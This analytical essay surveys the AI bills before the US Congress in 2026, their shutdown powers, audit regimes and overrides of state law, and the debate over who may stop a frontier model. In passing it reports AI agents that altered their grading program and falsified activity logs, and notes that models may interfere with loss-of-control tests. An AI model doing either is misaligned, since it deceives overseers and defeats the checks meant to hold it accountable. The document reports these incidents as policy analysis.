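The morning after the election, Hashim said AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale attributed the result to many factors but thought AI had become a prominent issue for the first time, since both Republicans and Democrats raised job losses, utility bills and children's safety in their campaigns. These views are compatible, since an issue can be prominent without changing who wins.

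The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races.

The best evidence for this view is how campaigns spent their own money. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of its published messages for the most important battleground races. Super PACs read these messages because they cannot legally coordinate with candidates. Professionals who test their advertisements evidently thought the subject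 worked, though they may have been wrong. Most of the messages were about bills and tax breaks. A Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction was unusual.

South Carolina is the obvious case to examine because AI groups spent so much there and Andrews made an issue of it, calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Her win was remarkable for a Democrat in that state, but Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas, where AI groups spent little or nothing, so she might have won without the nickname. The Democratic wave was so large that it is hard to credit any single issue. Hashim and colleagues had predicted that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

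Their explanation before the vote still seems the most likely. AI added to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity prices that already favoured Democrats, and it mattered a great deal to a small number of people. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about assembling groups of such voters, as campaigners on guns and abortion have done. Such a group could decide a close race, but few important races in 2026 were close enough to test this.

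Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the public backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The data-centre votes and the exit poll show anger, but Congress can learn little from them about who should test a frontier model or be able to stop its release.

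## June to December 2026: the bills before Congress

On 4 June 2026, five months before the election, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill. She and Obernolte sought comments on the draft and seven weeks later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

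### The June draft: audits in exchange for state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page draft, much of which deals with schools, labour statistics and research funding. Its rules for frontier developers build on California's SB 53. A company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It would also have to report any critical safety incident within 15 days to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The draft counts any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as an incident, whereas most kinds of incident under SB 53 involve actual harm. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation.

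The main addition was a federal system of audits. CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company was following its plan, as Illinois's law requires, and also whether the plan was good enough.

According to Bullock, the licence matters because companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors who compete for business have a reason to be lenient. Illinois's law relies on "generally accepted" auditing standards and gives no agency explicit power to write better ones. CAISI could set minimum standards, examine an auditor's finances and revoke its licence. Federal rules could also require more informative safety plans. Bullock describes xAI's plan under SB 53 as bare and general, but California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

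The draft would not have let anyone block a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such power, and the draft only calls for CAISI's director to tell Congress which legal powers the centre lacks.

In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The sponsors' supporting document named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake".

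Bullock thought courts would read the phrase broadly. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft would override a state law on chatbot use if companies could comply only by training the chatbot differently. Bullock expected the draft to override part of a Texas law against building AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules on chatbots for children. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

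### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. Its override of state law covers three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them, and which incidents they must report to governments. The bill expressly preserves state laws on child safety, general laws that don't target AI developers, and states' own purchases of AI. The override is narrower than the June version but has no expiry date.

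The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

- Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
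- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

Verifiers would have more access than METR now has by agreement. They could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and they would also examine models that a company used only internally. They would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could still redact the public version, as Anthropic did with METR's November report, but the government would see the full report.

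Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had no duty to report to California.

The largest change from the June draft is that the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The July bill also added cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the June draft.

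The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, he would have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger existed.

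This would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not issue another letter like the one of 12 June for that reason. But an official who gave a different reason, such as Chinese access to a model, might still be able to use export controls.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

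Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. They cited the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps for a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them.

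The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people would object to an off switch. It is harder to decide who may order a company to use it, and the cited result does not cover that question.

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override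 state AI laws.

A duty of care goes further than a duty to publish a plan, because a company that fully followed a weak plan could still breach its duty of care. Such a duty resembles the central rule of California's vetoed SB 1047. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell how much of that rule they had kept.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported in September |
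|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations; main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Above 10^26 operations; duties grow with revenue and AI spending | "The most powerful AI systems" | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | The developer, checked by a licensed auditor | The developer, checked by an auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | The announcement includes no testing duty | Disputed |
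| Who can stop a model, and on what finding | Nobody | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Homeland Security, if the system can cause catastrophic harm | The government, if it judges the model unsafe |
| Appeal | Not applicable | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court after a final order | None announced | Federal court |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, rising to $10 million for defying an emergency order, with up to 10 years in prison if wilful | None announced | None reported |
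| State law | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Permanently overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No override announced | Overrides state AI laws, to an extent not yet public |

### What the companies ask for

OpenAI published its own proposal, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", on 2 June. Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan (2026), a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that frontier safety was a federal matter, and it was now offering Congress a federal framework. In November it went further and proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing each new threshold of ability.

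Anthropic asked for more than either House bill would provide. In June, Dario Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing and the power to block models that failed it. His November plan added compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside each company, a power to block risky training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

The FRONTIER Act is close to Amodei's plan on evaluators but differs most on timing, because it requires no government test or waiting period before release. A developer could release a new model on the day it published its report, and the Secretary could act only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei would let the government stop a model for failing a test. If the test is well designed, a failure is easier to establish in advance than an imminent catastrophe. The Senate draft's power to block a release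 is closer to his position.

### How each proposal would handle a jailbreak

Suppose a company that had $2 billion in revenue last year releases a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A week later, an outside researcher reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on the software that runs power grids. Nobody has yet used the jailbreak to do harm.

At present, the company could respond fastest, by repairing its safeguards or withdrawing the model that afternoon. The Commerce Department could also act within hours by sending a letter like the one Anthropic received. The department would not have to publish its evidence, and the company would have little chance of a quick court ruling on whether the letter was lawful. California could not stop the model, and the company would probably have no incident to report there because nobody had been hurt. If the company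 sold the model in Europe, the European Commission could demand documents and, if it found a serious risk, order a withdrawal.

Under the June draft, the jailbreak would count as a failure of the model's risk mitigation, so the company would have 15 days to report it to CAISI. The researcher could report it too. The auditor might call the safeguards inadequate, but neither the auditor nor CAISI could make the company withdraw the model. If the company's safety plan promised to suspend a model whose safeguards had failed, the US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general could ask a court to enforce the promise, though a company could avoid this by promising less in its plan.

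The FRONTIER Act has the stronger emergency power but the weaker reporting rule. It dropped the June draft's clause on failed safeguards, and a jailbreak that has caused no harm, theft of weights or loss of control does not clearly fit any of the remaining reporting categories. The government might therefore hear of such a jailbreak only from the researcher who found it, through a confidential channel. It may review reports the public sends through that channel, but it does not have to.

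The company's tier depends on three years of figures. If its revenue had grown from $400 million to $1 billion and then $2 billion, its total would be $3.4 billion, too little for the top tier. If it had earned $2 billion each year, for a total of $6 billion, and had also spent $10 billion on AI, it would need a licensed verifier. The verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

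The Secretary could act against a company in any tier without waiting for a verifier. If he thought the danger too urgent for a warning, he could issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the company received it. The company could request a hearing the next day, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. He would have to show the company his evidence and prove it was adequate, though an official he chose could run the hearing. If he upheld the order, he could replace it with a final one. A court could review whether he had acted reasonably only after he issued the final order.

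On that timetable, the company might have to wait a month to bring an ordinary challenge in court. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic written reasons and access to the evidence, but the episode could still have ended before a judge examined it.

It would also have been unclear whether Fable met the bill's definition. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic had shown that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. But the bill separately exempts public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to decide whether help counts as publicly available if three rival chatbots already give it.

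Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or turn off its model once he concluded that the model could cause catastrophic harm. The sponsors intend this to cover models with "insufficient guardrails" as well as those that escape control. Their announcement gives no deadline for the decision and no standard of proof.

The Senate draft would reportedly let the government block a release, but this model is already public. Unless the final text also covers recalls, the government would have to rely on the duty of care and argue that the company had not designed its safeguards to prevent such attacks, which lawyers could take months to settle.

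The answers would change if the company had published the weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, related companies and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A stranger who had downloaded a copy before the order could keep using it. A requirement to maintain an off switch has the same problem.

### The objections and the sponsors' answers

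The narrower override satisfied some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the override.

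The override would leave states more room to act than its opponents sometimes suggest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors are targeting the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state could not require developers to obtain a certificate before releasing a model. But a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, as in SB 1047, might survive because it does not obviously concern disclosure, auditing or incident reports. California's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI should also survive because it relies on a general doctrine.

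The bill also leaves employees who report problems without protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, points out that under the FRONTIER Act an employee could use the new reporting channel but might lose their job for it. The June draft would have given reinstatement and double back pay to workers punished for reporting violations of federal AI law. Bullock thought this clause added little, because state laws already protected people who reported violations, and wanted it to cover people who reported serious dangers that broke no law. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix this, but the sponsors removed the clause instead. The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers in October, whatever the reason, made the omission harder to defend.

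#### Measurement and thresholds

A licensed verifier would have to decide whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened and weigh those risks against uncertain benefits. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The definition also allows more useful models to be more dangerous, which may be sensible but deserves open debate.

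The sponsors respond by leaving the methods to regulators. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules, would approve each verifier's methods, and could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. This is more flexible than writing tests into a statute, but it depends on officials finding methods that do not yet exist. Bullock also notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

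The word "imminent" is also weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the definition might let the Secretary stop almost any model that poses a serious long-term danger. A court would probably expect something more urgent, but Congress could settle the question by requiring the disaster itself to be near.

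The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Unlike the European Commission, the Under Secretary also could not designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so such a model would stay outside federal oversight until Congress changed the law.

#### Capture

In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, answers the charge that regulation would crush small firms by saying that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is true of the expensive duties, but the basic duties to publish reports and disclose incidents have no minimum revenue, so they would also apply to a start-up that trained a large enough model. Few start-ups can afford to train one, and those that can should also be able to afford the reporting.

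A more serious danger is that AI companies will capture the verifiers. If only a few companies need a verifier, each verifier will depend on a few customers. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed. This may attract cautious firms to a risky business, but it removes one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful, leaving the loss of its licence as the main threat.

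Bullock's complaint about enforcement in the June draft still applies to the new bill. A company must answer its verifier's recommendations within 14 days and could be fined for missing the deadline or lying, but the bill contains no general penalty for rejecting the recommendations. The government would learn that the precautions were inadequate but might have to wait for an emergency to act.

#### Abuse of the shutdown power

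The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers a reason to fear any new power to stop models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a model could go offline for weeks without an official public explanation.

The bill partly addresses this fear. Congress would receive every order within three days, and the Secretary could not repeat a provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. A company could also go to court immediately to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. But Anthropic complained in March that officials had used lawful-sounding powers to punish it for its speech. A company that believed a provisional order was punishing it in the same way would probably have to wait for a final order before a judge could hear its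 claim.

Lieu defends a shutdown power by arguing that the government needs "clear authority and process" to deal with rogue models. In June the government stopped models without a clear statute, which partly supports him. Bullock makes the same case for federal legislation in general, arguing that if Congress does nothing, security agencies will handle each danger as it arises, with improvised powers and little protection for the company. That is a good argument for defining the power in law, but not for a definition as loose as the FRONTIER Act's.

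### Where the bills stand in December 2026

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after 23 July, when the House sent the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, Space and Technology. On 25 June, the science committee had already approved a smaller bill by Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would help whichever plan Congress chose, because every plan needs government staff who understand frontier models.

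In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, then said in September that he might hold one on AI. The main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models. The House sponsors would rely mainly on private verifiers, so the chambers disagree about testing as well as the power to block.

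Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers and their committees. Thune and Cruz will no longer decide which bills the Senate and its Commerce Committee consider, and Democrats will be able to demand a narrower override of state laws or none.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. With about 55 Senate seats, they fall about five votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, including about 34 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 12. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law shielding internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto.

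The FRONTIER Act would give Trump at least part of what he has asked Congress for, a national standard that would displace state AI laws. But it would replace the discretion his officials used in June with required findings, deadlines and eventual court review. Democrats who voted for it would be giving a new emergency power to Lutnick, who stopped Fable. A federal judge has found that the administration he serves in retaliated against the company behind Fable.

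## The main positions in December 2026 and where they part

People who agree that a frontier model could be dangerous disagree about the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Some would trust no government with that power, some think officials already have enough authority, and some want a stronger version. Others think judging one model at a time misses the real danger.

| Position | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
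|---|---|---|
| Private control under ordinary law | Its developer, or a court | A breach of general law, or a concrete and near threat |
| Voluntary cooperation with executive discretion | Its developer at officials' request, or officials in an emergency | National security, as officials judge it |
| A statutory power to test and block | A government agency, within limits set by law | Unacceptable risk found in a required test |
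| An international slowdown or ban | Governments acting together | The ability the system would have, before anyone builds it |

### Private control under ordinary law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls his approach "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

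The Cato Institute (2026) urges caution about new AI rules because regulators cannot know how the technology will develop. It compares predicting AI's future now with predicting the internet's in 1996, and argues that a rule written for foreseeable uses may prevent better ones. It cites Europe, where concerns about privacy law kept companies from launching some AI products early on. Cato would first ask whether existing law already covers a harm, since many supposed AI questions are older arguments about speech, privacy or children's safety online.

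California's nuisance suit against OpenAI shows that a state can use general law against a frontier developer. But general law can be slow, and the state sued four months after the break-in became public. That delay may be acceptable when a file is stolen, but not when a power grid is disabled. Thierer's exception for concrete threats is therefore important, but someone has to decide when it applies, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did.

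This position also needs an act of Congress, because without one the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would stay in place. Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must override the states' differing rules.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects both the fear of runaway AI and the idea of a national race. It describes a single global market in which users choose from American and Chinese products, and costs and customers limit what AI companies can do. This describes how most people use AI well, but it is less useful for a model that a company runs only internally, since no customer can reject it.

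### Voluntary cooperation with executive discretion

The White House wants to keep the government's role small but still be able to act. In Executive Order 14409, it credits American success to refusing "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and invites developers to show the government their most capable models. These aims are compatible if dangers change faster than Congress can legislate, because officials can revise a classified test whenever models improve while leaving most of the industry alone.

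Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that a government may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if it acts early, and may miss its chance if it waits too long. Discretion is attractive because it seems to avoid both errors, letting officials wait and still stop a model within hours.

The drawback is that nobody else knows what will make them act. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote after the June order that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). They expected companies to delay new models as a result. Londono had warned in May that an administration that responded to every advance with panic and heavier regulation would not have much of a policy.

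The White House's legislative framework asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers into suppressing lawful political expression, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. That would protect what a model may say about politics, but not a company that receives a national-security order to withdraw a model.

### A statutory power to test and block

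Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would regulate frontier models much as governments regulate aircraft. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he did not ask for this in 2023 and 2024 because the dangers were still too vague to test for, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic supported disclosure laws first, partly to gather evidence for stricter ones.

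He now thinks there is enough evidence. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, adds that if AI becomes a grave security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to deal with it, and it cannot acquire the necessary expertise in days or months. Running audits now would give officials practice before they face harder decisions. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, also want Congress rather than the states to act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

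Tom Wheeler of Brookings, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that an absence of rules lets AI companies "act unilaterally in their own interest" (Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*). But he also warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin for Brookings, therefore relies on the duty of care, an old common-law principle that a supplier must anticipate and reduce the harm its product may do. The government would oversee safety standards without dictating how companies meet them. A duty of care is more flexible than a fixed test, but courts usually apply it after the harm has occurred.

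Supporters of a statute disagree about who should do the testing. Amodei would accept either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, proposes copying the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new private testing industry.

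Khan also found a weakness in OpenAI's June proposal, which would require a government evaluation before a model's release. The evaluators could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. If they had too few staff, the evaluation would become a formality.

### An agreed slowdown or a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, describes its terms, including an indefinite pause on AI development, a cabinet department for AI and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill also directs the administration to seek agreements with other countries.

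Supporters of a ban argue that testing models one by one works only if someone can tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at the November protest for a ban on self-improving AI, had accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). *Who Can Say No?*, the paper that quotes him, also cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If that is right, aviation is a poor model for regulating AI, because aviation regulators learn from crashes, and no one could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

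Amodei partly agrees with the campaigners. He wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and need much stricter rules. He disagrees with them about when that point will come and what to do before then.

A ban also has to specify what it prohibits. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines, especially against AI that nobody could control or contain. But the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book he reviews, doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, since many also have harmless uses. A ban on superintelligence avoids that problem by prohibiting a level of ability, but inspectors must recognise that level before a developer reaches it. Thierer warned in 2023 that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance (TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls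 Access to AI*).

A milder proposal would slow development only until governments had rules in place. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* describes a panel on which one speaker said that "pauses don't work". Another replied that the laboratories were asking for "a pause for governance", not a pause in the technology.

### Groups that fit none of the four

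Many labour, consumer and civil-liberties groups want things that none of these positions puts first. A power to block catastrophic models does not help workers whose employers replace them with ordinary models, or people whom the police use those models to watch. Amodei proposes wage insurance and tax incentives to discourage layoffs, but as a policy separate from testing.

These groups also have reasons to distrust each position. Relying on ordinary law suits them only if the states can keep adding to it, which Cato opposes. Bullock notes that child-safety advocates opposed the June draft in Congress because it might have cancelled state rules on chatbots without offering children anything in return. The American Civil Liberties Union supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, but defending a supplier's right to refuse surveillance work doesn't mean it wants suppliers to set the limits.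 The groups also don't all agree with one another, since Public Knowledge supports the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether the state or the companies are the greater danger

Almost every side treats the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as evidence for its own position. Free-market critics think it shows that the government punishes companies for refusing to cooperate. The Pentagon's view is that Anthropic, a supplier, wanted a veto over the armed forces. Supporters of a statute take the episode as a reason to write limits on officials into law.

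People who worry more about companies emphasise how few companies there are. Wheeler warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing (Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025)). Chesterman writes that "a handful of men" control the main chokepoints in frontier AI.

Amodei fears both. A government with an army of autonomous drones would not need soldiers, who might refuse an unlawful order, and it could use AI to infer the private details of every citizen's life. He would still let the government block models, but only on the four grounds. An agency could keep a model from the public and still use it itself, so a law on blocking should also say what the government may do with a blocked model.

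The public evidence of abuse in 2026 is stronger against the state than against the companies. A federal judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although an appeals court saw no link between the speech and the officials' actions in the part of the case before it. The companies' clearest failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, looks like carelessness rather than abuse. But government decisions leave memoranda that a court can demand, while most decisions about training never become public, so this comparison probably makes the companies look better than they are.

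### Whether anyone can measure the danger well enough

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the obvious test case. Mowshowitz, in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, described the jailbreak that led to it as narrow, and critics of the withdrawal order concluded that officials could not tell a small flaw from an emergency. Officials replied that a small flaw matters more in a more capable model. Amodei would set the test and the standard in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them once a case arises.

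How well that would work depends on the danger. Testers can measure hacking ability directly by seeing how far a model gets in a simulated network. They cannot safely test a biological weapon in the same way. Loss of control is harder still to test for, because the model may interfere with the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report what the UN's scientific panel found about OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

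The evidence for a power to block is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and weakest for loss of control, which supporters of a ban fear most. They see the weak tests as a reason to stop, while under Thierer's approach the lack of a demonstrated threat is a reason to continue. Further experiments can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

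Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating individual models or their uses, which would reduce reliance on such tests. An inspector could then examine a company's security and incident handling even when nobody knew how dangerous its latest model was. This approach would be better at catching carelessness than at deciding whether a particular model should be released.

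### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* accepts the usual objection to a pause by the United States alone. Chinese developers are close to the frontier, so they could catch up and move ahead during the pause, and the danger might come from a Chinese model instead. Advocates of a slower pace have two responses: hold China back or make a deal with it. Amodei's September essay includes both, while LawAI proposes using the restrictions on China as a bargaining chip to get a deal.

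The Internet Governance Project calls it incoherent to ask for worldwide cooperation while denying China advanced chips and accusing its companies of theft. But rivals have cooperated before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

Checking compliance is the harder problem. Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that verification would be fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He adds that countries would comply when it suited them, and that the benefits of AI would make long restraint unpopular. Chesterman observes that major changes in global institutions usually follow a catastrophe, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. The agreement to protect the ozone layer is an exception, so an AI treaty before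 a disaster is unlikely but possible.

The China objection is weak against a short delay before release, like that of GPT-5.6, but strong against a pause of several years by one country, so supporters of a long pause generally want an international agreement. Restraining only one company raises a different objection. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the June order slowed the most safety-focused laboratory and might slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, without a well-considered safety reason.

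### Whether to trust the companies that warn

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues that the companies' own warnings settle whether the government should act. Industries do not normally ask for regulation or say that their products could cause a catastrophe, so when they do, she writes, the debate "should be over" (Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*). She wants independent reviewers inside the companies and government safety reviews to start immediately, and a commission to report on the rest within six months.

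In 2025, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* took the opposite view from Amodei, arguing that an established company's call for regulation always deserves suspicion because the rules may keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace because Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

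Specific proposals are better evidence than general warnings. Chesterman says technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any particular version of it. That description fits OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, better than it fits Anthropic. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also proposed penalties tied to worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, and wanted state rules to stay unless Congress matched its proposal. Amodei has also argued for exempting smaller companies, according to another article in Lawfare. That weakens the charge that he wants to keep out start-ups, though a challenger would still face the full cost once it reached the frontier.

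Congress can take the companies' warnings seriously without letting them write the rules, and it does not need their permission to regulate. According to the first Lawfare article, 80 percent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress.

### Whether institutions are giving control away

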